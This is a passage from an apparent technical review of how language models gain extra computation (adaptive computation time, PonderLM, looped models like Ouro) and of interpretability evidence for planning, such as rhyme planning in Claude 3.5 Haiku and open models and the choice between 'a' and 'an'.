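A Ray's own example of pondering was Adaptive Computation Time, a method older than the transformer. Graves (2016) developed it in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward from each item to the next. They normally update this state once per item. Graves allowed several updates per item and added a halting unit, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network moves on to the next item when these numbers add up to at least 0.99.

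If the halting unit outputs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the total passes 0.99 at the third update, so the network stops there. Its final prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from the three updates, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and the remaining 0.3. As long as the number of updates stays the same, this average varies smoothly with the halting unit's outputs, so gradient descent can train the halting unit together with the rest of the network.

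Graves noted that a network with no limit on its updates tends to ponder every input for as long as possible. He therefore put a price on time, so that training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \tau \sum_t \big(N(t) + R(t)\big).$$

N(t) is the number of updates at item t, R(t) is the weight left for the last update, and τ scales the penalty. In the example, the penalty is 3.3τ.

The extra updates helped greatly on artificial problems that take many steps. In one, the network received up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to work out whether the number of 1s was odd. An ordinary small network got almost 40 per cent wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the penalty on computation time was small enough, the average error fell below 5 per cent, and the successful networks took more updates on longer lists. On a sorting problem, errors fell from about 12 per cent to 6 per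 cent, but the best networks did roughly nine times as much computation.

Graves trained networks to predict Wikipedia, including the code that formats its pages, one character at a time. The networks used far fewer extra updates than on the artificial problems, and these updates hardly reduced the loss.

However, the networks did take extra updates at the spaces between words, and even more at commas and full stops. The character after a full stop is nearly always a space, so the extra updates there can't have been much use for the immediate prediction. Graves speculated that the network was working on the next word or clause. If so, it was preparing for later characters, which training can reward in a recurrent network because the state passes from one character to the next. A high loss at some character doesn't mean that extra updates there would help, and the network took none on two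 long identification numbers, which no amount of computation could have predicted.

Graves also found that penalizing the expected number of updates didn't reduce pondering. This variant treated the halting numbers as probabilities of stopping. Suppose a network gives a 0.98 chance of stopping at the first update, no chance at the next eight, and near certainty at the tenth. The expected number is about 1.2, but the network still carries out all ten updates, and its tenth prediction has a weight of only 0.02 in the average. Networks trained this way made the values at the last update so large that they dominated the average anyway, so the penalty stayed small even though the networks performed many updates. The penalty Graves settled on can't fall below the number of updates the network performs.

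### Extra positions and extra passes

The simplest way to add computation to a transformer is to add positions. During training, developers insert pause tokens, which have no meaning of their own, after each real token. Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, that serves the same purpose. Both let the network do more computation, but not in a longer chain of dependent steps.

Quiet-STaR, a method from 2024, lengthens the chain of computation before each prediction by having the model write a short rationale in ordinary words at each token of an existing text. Reinforcement learning rewards rationales that make the text that follows more probable, but nobody specifies what the rationales should say. Because the reward comes from predicting existing text, this is a fairly direct case of a predictive objective training a model to reason before it predicts. The method takes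 a lot of computation, because the model must write many tokens for each one it predicts.

More recent methods lengthen the chain without writing anything. A looped transformer sends its state back through the same layers several times before it makes a prediction. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *PonderLM*, feed back the prediction instead. After an ordinary pass, the network has a probability for every possible next token. Each token also has an embedding, the list of numbers that the network receives when it reads that token. PonderLM averages the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and adds the result to the input at the current position:

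$$\mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} + \sum_v p_v\, \mathbf{e}_v .$$

If the first pass after "she peeled" gives "an" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.4, the second pass receives the embedding of "peeled" plus 0.6 times the embedding of "an" and 0.4 times the embedding of "a". The network normally does this three times, then makes its final prediction on a fourth pass. Training scores only that final prediction, using ordinary log loss.

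Zeng and colleagues compared several methods using a 70-million-weight Pythia model and 30 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They reported perplexity, which converts to these log losses:

| Method | 3 extra steps | 6 extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Feeding back the last state | 2.75 | 2.73 |
| Looping the layers | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| PonderLM | 2.65 | 2.61 |

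Three PonderLM steps reduced the ordinary model's loss of 2.83 by 0.18, so the model typically gave the actual next token a probability about 20 per cent higher. Pondering therefore improves the prediction of ordinary text, at least in a small transformer. How the network receives the extra computation also matters, since six pause tokens in the table reduced the loss much less than three loops did.

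Pause tokens may do better in larger models. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with three pause tokens after every real one and compared them with looped and pondering models that used about the same computation. At 70 million weights, the pause model was again behind, with a loss of 2.79 against 2.71 for looping. At 410 million weights, the gap narrowed to 2.28 against 2.27. A larger network probably makes better use of the extra positions, though two sizes are too few to be sure.

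Zeng and colleagues estimated that a pondering model with 2.55 billion weights has the same loss as an ordinary model with 6.9 billion. The pondering model saves memory but not running time, because it makes four passes for each prediction, which together take about as much computation as a single pass through 10 billion weights.

The researchers also trained an ordinary 70-million-weight model for four times as long, to match the pondering model's total training computation, and the pondering model still had the lower loss. In *PonderLM-2*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) also reported a benefit when the models used equal computation to run. Their version feeds the network's last state back as one hidden thought before each token. With 1.4 billion weights, it outperformed an ordinary model twice its size.

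The network can also benefit from more specific material than its own output. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict concepts that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from another model, and mixed those predictions into the trained model's internal states. This worked better than both ordinary next-token training and pause tokens.

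### What happens between the passes

PonderLM blends the network's candidates for the next word into one list of numbers and feeds it back for a second pass. On that pass, the network might be able to look ahead by working out what would follow "an" or "a", then revise the odds, but the blending prevents it from extending each candidate separately, as beam search does. Low-ranked candidates still matter, since using the top 100 instead of the top 10 reduced perplexity from 15.18 to 14.21. Using the whole vocabulary made almost no further difference.

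Some worked examples from a 2.8-billion-weight model look more like recall than lookahead, because they don't involve any words after the one the model has to predict. For "The largest ocean on Earth is the", the leading candidate after the first pass was "oceans". "Pacific" took the lead on the second pass and had a probability of 0.77 on the last. For "The opposite of north is", "directions" led after the first two passes, and "south" took the lead only on the third. The early candidates would be poor guesses at the next word, but they seem to identify the topic, which may help the next pass retrieve the answer.

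These are a handful of selected factual prompts, so they are weak evidence about how models handle poems or chess problems. Zeng and colleagues left open what the network does while it ponders, including whether it learns to reflect on its predictions. They did find that the predictions changed steadily less from one step to the next over ten steps.

### Looped layers and the pull towards maximum depth

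The largest experiment of this kind is Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). Each model runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. After each loop, it makes a prediction, and an exit gate, like Graves's halting unit, gives a probability of stopping there.

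If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the chance of stopping is 0.1 at the first loop, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 at the second, and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315 at the third. The remaining 0.315 goes to the fourth. Training multiplies the log loss of each loop's prediction by that loop's chance and adds the results, so the gate can lower the total by giving higher chances to the loops that predict best.

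Zhu and colleagues explain that with the prediction loss alone, the gate ends up always stopping at the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so gradient descent raises the probability of stopping at them. They then receive more of the training, which improves them further and raises that probability again. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for spreading the stopping probability over all four loops.

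This agrees with A Ray's expectation and with what Graves had noticed in much smaller networks nine years earlier. When more computation improves predictions and carries no penalty, next-token training teaches the model to use all of it. But because of feedback between the gate and the loops, the gate can favour the last loop far more than that loop's contribution justifies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored 41 per cent after one loop, 60 after two, and 67 after both three and four. When the researchers ran it for more loops than it had trained with, the score fell slowly, to 64 per cent at eight.

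Zhu and colleagues also trained small models on invented biographies and estimated how much information each model had stored. The estimate was about two bits per weight with or without looping, so looping didn't help the models memorize facts.

It helped a great deal when models had to combine facts. In one task, a model had to evaluate nested sums and products in arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts, without writing any intermediate results. With (3 × 9) + 5, for example, the answer is 9. These are the accuracies on the longest expressions, those of length 24:

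| Network | Layers | Times run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Looped | 2 | 6 | 78.0% |
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 11.0% |
| Looped | 3 | 4 | 92.2% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 1 | 34.8% |

The looped networks did the same amount of computation as the 12-layer one but had only a sixth or a quarter as many layers to train. They probably did better because a nested expression needs the same operation many times. A looped network can learn the operation once and reuse it, but an ordinary network has to learn it again in each layer.

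The same advantage would apply to internal search. An ordinary transformer needs a separate copy of a circuit for each candidate word it evaluates at a position. A looped one could in principle evaluate "orange" on one loop and "marigold" on the next, using the same weights. Looping would then make search more competitive with storing rules, since it adds computation but no storage. This is a reason to expect more internal search in looped models, but the experiments on arithmetic and biographies don't test for it.

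### Which tokens get the extra steps

One would expect a network that can vary how long it computes on each token to spend longer on the difficult ones. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a separate gate to each pass of PonderLM. Each gate is a small network that outputs a number for every token, and the model stops processing any token whose number falls below 0.0001. Training penalises the lowest tenth of these numbers, which pushes them further down and makes some tokens stop early. With a weaker penalty, hardly any did, which is another sign that prediction loss by itself favours using every available step.

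On ordinary text, harder tokens tended to get more computation. Tokens that stopped at the second step had an average loss of about 1.0, and those that stopped at the fourth had about 2.5. But tokens that stopped at the first step had a higher loss than those that stopped at the second. Some of these may have resembled Graves's identification numbers, which are hard to predict but gain little from extra computation.

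With computation held equal, the learned gates also gave a lower loss than rules that stopped a preset share of tokens at each step. But in a five-step model, the gates removed only about 10 per cent of the computation, and the loss was 2.729. A model that took four steps on every token had a loss of 2.728 and needed less computation. So on ordinary text, most of the benefit seems to come from the extra passes themselves, and little from choosing which tokens get them.

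Varying the number of loops by token may matter more in mathematics, where most of the difficulty is in a few tokens. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested Ouro and another looped model, Huginn, on school-level word problems. For the same average number of loops, both models solved more problems when a gate set the number for each token than when every token got the same number. Ouro still performed well with an average of about 2.5 loops.

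### A model that reads its own continuations

All these models have more computation, but none is given any information about the future. Du and colleagues provided some, in the closest thing so far to a test of Maxwell's beam-amplified model. Like Maxwell, they start with an ordinary trained model, but it generates random continuations instead of running beam search, and a second network learns to use them however it can.

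Before each prediction, the ordinary model samples five continuations of five tokens each. The lower layers of the new network start as copies of the ordinary model and process the text so far and each continuation separately. One or two added layers at the top can then read everything together. The network uses the continuations both during training and afterwards.

The researchers first tried it on logical formulas of the kind that Lin and colleagues had used in their proof. Each had 15 variables and 64 clauses, close to the ratio at which such formulas are hardest to solve. They turned every formula into a collection of strings of 0s and 1s, in which a string became about 78 per cent less probable with each clause it violated. A model received the first five digits of a string and had to predict the other ten. It never saw the formula itself and had to learn the pattern from examples.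 These are the averages over 50 formulas:

| Network | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary layers | 0.489 | 87.5% |
| 4 ordinary layers | 0.486 | 87.8% |
| 5 ordinary layers | 0.476 | 88.6% |
| 3 ordinary layers and 1 lookahead layer | 0.476 | 88.9% |
| 3 ordinary layers and 2 lookahead layers | 0.476 | 88.9% |

One lookahead layer helped as much as two ordinary layers, and a second lookahead layer gave no further improvement. The results were similar when the model filled in missing letters, such as turning "d-s--e-a-c-" into "discrepancy", and when it inflected words in 52 languages, such as producing "sparking" from "spark" and a grammatical description.

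These figures alone seem to support Maxwell's idea, because a model that reads its own guesses about the future predicts better than one that doesn't. Du and colleagues then tested whether the guesses mattered. They kept the trained networks unchanged and made the continuations more and more random, until the text was almost meaningless. Accuracy fell rapidly on the inflection task but only slightly on the formulas and the missing letters.

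For those two tasks, then, most of the improvement had little to do with looking ahead. With five continuations of five tokens, the top layer has 25 extra positions to read from, and the network had apparently learned to use them for additional computation, as it might use filler tokens. This is especially surprising for the formulas, which the researchers chose because the next digit depends on all the digits that could follow. The design may be part of the reason, since nothing in the top layers marks which tokens are real text and which are guesses. Du and colleagues suggested adding such a mark.

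A short lookahead would more naturally help with inflection. To continue "run" correctly, a model must choose between the "n" of "running" and the "s" of "runs", which depends on the ending. A sampled continuation is likely to contain the right ending, so the network can use it to choose the letter.

Even there, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from lookahead, because the researchers scrambled the continuations only after training, when the network already depended on them. A network trained with meaningless strings from the start might have learned to do just as well without them. Measuring the value of the continuations would require training that network too and comparing the two.

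Another of their tests suggests that the models did about as well with one likely future as with many, although the theory favoured adding up many. When they made the sampling less random, so that the five continuations were usually the same, no model got worse. Using fewer or shorter continuations generally lowered accuracy slightly. The method ran about 60 times more slowly than an ordinary model, so it is not a practical way to use fewer layers.

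The experiment is a reason to interpret other results cautiously, because adding some form of lookahead to a model nearly always adds computation as well, and either can lower the loss. It is therefore unclear which one produced the gains from latent lookahead training. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of steps in the same order and remove only the information about later tokens from one of them.

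### Models that also write out their reasoning

Most leading models today get extra computation by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Developers also train these models with rewards, so GPT-5.4's results on star graphs can't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, even when the model answers without written reasoning.

Ouro is a cleaner case. Zhu and colleagues made a reasoning version by training the finished models further on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and programming. They then tried reinforcement learning, but it brought no significant improvement. The reasoning version's abilities therefore came from learning to predict text, although much of that text was worked solutions they selected for the purpose.

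This version writes out its reasoning and also loops before each token. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and science, the smaller model solved 2 per cent of the problems with one loop per token, 60 per cent with two and 72 per cent with four. Writing at length did not make up for the missing loops. The differences are probably larger than they would be for single predictions, since one bad token early in a long solution can make the rest wrong. Using more loops than the model was trained with also lowered accuracy, and the larger model's score fell from 76 per cent to 39 per cent at eight loops.

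## Signs of planned words inside trained language models

Researchers have also looked inside trained language models for signs of a word the model has yet to write. The weakest evidence is that a probe can predict the later word from the model's activations. Steering, which means changing those activations, gives stronger evidence if it makes a different word appear later. Researchers call this forward planning. In backward planning, the change also alters the words in between so that they lead up to the new word.

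### A readable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why reading a later word from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model planned it. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could read "12" from its activations at "6", because 12 always comes three steps later, even though the model only adds two each time.

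Forward planning alone can also be trivial. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whether or not it had worked out the capital. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context that suits the word.

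Hanna and Ameisen applied this standard to a method that Dong and colleagues used in 2025 as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt often predicted which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 with eight billion weights, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually their choice didn't change.

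This rules out a choice stored only at the end of the prompt. The model could still read the original story at every other position, so it may have chosen the animal again from there, or chosen it later. The sentences give little sign of preparation. One mentions "a small, curious fox", but a cat or a squirrel could just as easily be small and curious.

How well a probe can predict later tokens also depends on the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on a mixed collection of ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than such guessing would. A rhyme narrows the choice of a later word without fixing the words before it, which is why so many of these studies use verse.

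### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the first causal evidence that a language model plans its rhymes. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models, the first line of a couplet about somebody who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had expected the model to improvise, picking a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line. To check, they replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute, whose features they could label, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later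 promoted the word at the end of the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Injecting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made "green" the likely last word. These changes worked at the line break but had no effect at any other token they tried.

The researchers also found evidence of backward planning when they traced the word "like". The "rabbit" features had promoted it through features for making comparisons. A comparison suits a rabbit better than a habit, and the line with "habit" has no comparison.

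In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. This figure counts only the last word, so it measures forward planning. In some of the published lines, the earlier words also lead up to the new one. After a first line about moonlight, the model steered towards "green" wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In other lines they don't, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", from a verse about a bot named Claude. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether their tools had missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

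### Rhymes in open models

Outsiders can't repeat that experiment, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method to look for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose ten families of rhyme and had another model write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "sick" rhymes to "pain" rhymes, they averaged its activations at the end of 85 lines of each kind and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token of a new first line and let the model write the second line.

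In most of the models, steered couplets ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered couplets ended in the correct one. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Without steering, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues measured backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" often writes "trick", the line itself must lead towards that rhyme, because nothing else in the prompt suggests it. In all the models, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance. The rates for steered lines were close to those for ordinary ones. The researchers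 concluded that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as one billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and traced how the models completed them. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. It generally showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that represent being near a line's end became active, and these made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Strengthening these features early in the line made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing them cut rhyming accuracy to below 20 per cent in all but the smallest model, even on couplets the models had rhymed correctly before.

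This is mostly the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. But the rhyme sound still influenced the later word. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet, the models with 8 and 14 billion weights produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers compared the model's original second lines with those it wrote while being steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word from each line and had the model complete it, again steering towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the steered lines to set up that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from those lines. It reached it about equally often from both. Without steering, the model still ended the lines written for the new rhyme with the old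 one nearly 60 per cent of the time.

In a few couplets, the model did have features for one particular word before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen took a feature for "night" from one couplet and strengthened it while the model continued a children's story. This changed a sentence about following a cat into one about seeing a cat "in the night". Strengthening a feature for "dream" similarly produced "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of such attempts gave a coherent sentence that led up to the word and included it.

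### Looking back at a rhyme or storing a plan

Ma and Rui asked where a model keeps the information that determines its rhyme. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". During a run on one line, they replaced the activations at one position with those from the other line, and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. Replacing all layers at once gave these results for some of the larger models:

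| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied on information at the line break to produce the rhyme. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of all three families, but the other two models didn't use it. Detecting a word with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to plan.

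The middle column is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because replacing every layer at "fright" with the activations for "fear" is nearly the same as editing the prompt. Any model that looks back at the first line when choosing a rhyme will then rhyme with "fear", whether or not it planned. The line-break test avoids this problem because the model can still read "fright". When the rhyme changes anyway, the model must be relying on something it stored after reading that word.

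In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced that dependence to five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network. Replacing only what these heads carried changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing everything at the best single layer. These estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of lines. The heads may carry only a sound for the next line to match, whereas the Haiku study found features for specific words that the model might use.

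### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues report planning in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen report little backward planning in any of theirs. Both tested Qwen 3, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Much of it comes from what each test counts as planning. Maar and colleagues test whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance. A line could pass because of a single late word, since "golden" makes "light" more likely even if nothing earlier in the line prepares for it. Phrases like "in the night" are the same kind of short-range preparation. In the Gemma 2 model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, two attention heads carried much of the steering effect, and these heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

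The interventions also differ. An average over 85 lines captures everything that distinguishes one group from the other, which may include subject matter. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably often about darkness and stars, so a vector made from them could push the next line towards those subjects and make an "-ight" word likely without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that their search had identified as rhyme sounds. This is more targeted, but they acknowledge that the search missed many such features, so it may have left part of the plan in place.

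The prompts may matter too. Maar and colleagues used lines from ten rhyme families and sampled 50 continuations for each line. Hanna and Ameisen used lines on many subjects, without restricting the rhymes, and took only the most probable continuation of each. Running both tests on the same couplets would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

The studies found evidence of short-range planning in many open models, but of planning across a whole line in very few. In Maxwell's cheese poem, a writer would have to judge at "marigold" whether a good rhyme could follow seven words later. Haiku's "rabbit" features were active about that far ahead of the rhyme. The open Qwen models mostly select the rhyme when they reach it.

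### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" came up in the 2020 discussion as a simple case of possible lookahead that the ordinary loss rewards directly.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen 3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". Of their 458 prompts, 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". Every model got at least 80 per cent of the "a" cases right, though the two smallest did so by always choosing "a". Only the 14-billion-weight model passed 80 per cent on the "an" cases.

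Inside the models, features for "accountant" were active before the models produced the article "an". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had gotten right. Multiplying the features by five greatly raised the probability of "an" in cases the models had gotten wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the default and choosing it doesn't require predicting the noun. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

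Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" promotes "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they changed the feature while holding all later features fixed, its effect on "an" became much weaker, so most of the effect must pass through intermediate steps, including features for choosing an article.

Another possibility is that models treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this by testing verb agreement. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is", because the next word is "1". Small models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The larger models chose the verb correctly, and features for "1" contributed to that choice.

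The skill doesn't transfer evenly to other languages. On a similar choice between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no Qwen model got more than 60 per cent of the "la" cases right, and few features for the coming noun were active. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, swapping the features for the coming noun produced the expected measure word up to 52 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning one case at a time, starting with the cases that matter most for the loss, rather than developing one general mechanism.

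Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in three smaller models, with one to three billion weights. They first tested whether the models memorize an article for each word or learn something like a rule. In each model's list of numbers for a word, they found a single direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, but it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

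They then invented 500 words for each model by generating lists of numbers similar to those that represent real words. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence containing each invented word, and the English translation started with "I saw". Changing only the vowel-sound direction switched the model's preference between "a" and "an". The invented words weren't in the training data, so the models couldn't have memorized an article for them.

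In ordinary text, the noun hasn't appeared when the model chooses "a" or "an". Kim and Lee trained a simple map from the model's state just before the article to its state one position later, where it predicts the noun. In late layers, the map's top five guesses included the actual noun about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only cases where the model's first guesses were right for both the article and the noun, so this figure applies to predictable nouns. They also ran the map in reverse to find the vowel-sound direction in the earlier state. Changing the state along that direction reversed up to 84 to 90 per cent of the article choices.

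These results fit a model that predicts a noun and then selects the article that matches its sound, but the causality could partly run the other way. By the late layers, the model may already have selected "an", and a map that predicts the noun can use that selection as evidence that the noun starts with a vowel. Running the map in reverse might then find the article selection itself, and changing that would change the article. The experiments on "accountant" don't have this weakness, because they changed features for a particular noun.

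Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models. When the answer to a question was "an eye" and they steered the models towards "a heart" at the question mark, the models used "an" less and "a" more. This is consistent with the finding that only the 14-billion-weight Qwen model was reliable, because a small model's forecast can shift the odds of an article without being strong enough to overcome the model's general preference for "a". Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of this in the models with four and eight billion weights, which had far fewer active features for the coming noun when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right.

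The studies of article choice are the best evidence so far of lookahead in ordinary language models, because they show that the models represent the noun itself and use it instead of relying only on stored ratios. But this lookahead covers only one word, and the model needs no plan beyond that.

### How far ahead written reasoning extends

Models that write out their reasoning would benefit from knowing in advance where it will lead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer, the upcoming words and the total length of the reasoning from a model's activations as it reasoned. They studied two models on 12 kinds of task: Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, and a smaller Qwen 2.5 model that they had trained on those tasks by reinforcement learning.

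One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in writing. Until the models reached the last digit, the probes did no better than guessing. Right after that digit, the probe for the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.97, and the probe for Qwen 3 gave it 0.94. One would expect this if the models were only keeping count, since the last digit can always change the answer.

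On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often detect an answer within the first few words, but it was usually less accurate than the one the model gave when it had to reply without written reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this early answer as a rough impression, not the result of completed internal reasoning.

When predicting the next two words of the smaller model's reasoning, the probes had the right word among their top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy fell for words further ahead, except on tasks with a very regular written format. For most tasks, the probes couldn't reliably predict how long the reasoning would be. They could for the counting task, but there the length of the reasoning can be inferred from the length of the list.

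These results suggest that the models mostly work out their reasoning as they write it. But the probes tested only for answers, nearby words and length, so the results don't rule out other kinds of plan, such as a decision to try a particular method. A probe may also be too weak to detect a plan that exists.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided choosing in advance what to look for. They trained a separate network to compress groups of a model's activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much the codes from before the output had in common with those from later on. Their measure was mutual information,

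$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If two codes each have two equally common values and always match, the mutual information is one bit. If they are unrelated, it is zero.

The distance over which the codes shared information depended on the task. When a task required looking further ahead, as in finding a path, the activations before the output contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. In text governed by local grammar, the information was mostly about the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once extended the range only modestly. The method gives averages over many examples and can't show whether the model used the information in its activations.

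### Several candidates or one goal

Maxwell was concerned about a network that searches through possible continuations. The planned words found so far could instead be single goals that the model retrieves and then writes towards. Someone who has learned that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" can use the rhyme without comparing possible lines.

The most direct sign that a model considers more than one planned word comes from Haiku, in which features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together at the line break. When the researchers suppressed one, the model used the other. This shows that the model had more than one candidate available, but not that it had tried out a line for each and chosen the better one, as beam search would. Both words rhyme with the same phrase, so stored associations could activate both, and the model could then use the one that better fits a story about a carrot.

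Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied problems with more than one correct answer and found that, before a model wrote one correct continuation, its activations also contained information about others that it didn't use. The amount varied with task difficulty and model quality. But activations can contain information about an unused route without the model having considered that route. Both routes depend on the same graph in the prompt, so a model that has represented the graph will have information about each of them even if it only works out one.

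The experiments on "a" and "an" don't settle the matter either. A model could add up the probabilities of several nouns, as in the "she peeled" example, or it could pick "accountant" and ignore the rest. The features that Hanna and Ameisen traced in their example fit the second, simpler explanation.

None of the language-model studies shows the internal search that mesa-optimisation requires. Even in the chess network, where the evidence for using later moves is stronger, the original tests followed only one line of play. A more convincing experiment would find two candidate words inside a model, make one harder to lead up to, and check whether the model switches to the other before it starts writing the line.

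### Training on the model's own writing

Some of this planning may come from the further training that developers give chat models after they have learned to predict text. Part of that training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for good ones. In teacher forcing, forecasting a later word helps only if the author wrote that word. When a model trains on its own writing, it can make the forecast come true, and a reward for the finished answer also strengthens whatever earlier computation helped to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this training puts more pressure on models to plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through such further training, so we can't tell from its rhymes what text prediction does by itself.

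In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The further training made the models worse at predicting every kind of existing text tested, including conversations with chat assistants. Training them again on the same kinds of text didn't fully restore this ability.

The further-trained models had become much better at predicting their own writing. They gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. They also reused phrases across answers to the same prompt. When the researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word phrase for each prompt appeared in about 60 per cent of its answers on average. Such phrases tended to come in the same order, with more varied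 text between them. Li and colleagues describe them as an implicit blueprint for the answer.

When each model was writing its own text, probes also predicted the next few tokens more accurately in a version of Llama 2 trained with human feedback than in the original. Li and colleagues call this thinking ahead, but they also note that the feedback-trained model writes more predictable text. A stock phrase is easy to forecast from its first few words, whether or not the model chose it in advance. Without an intervention, the experiment can't distinguish planning from a habit of using stock phrases.

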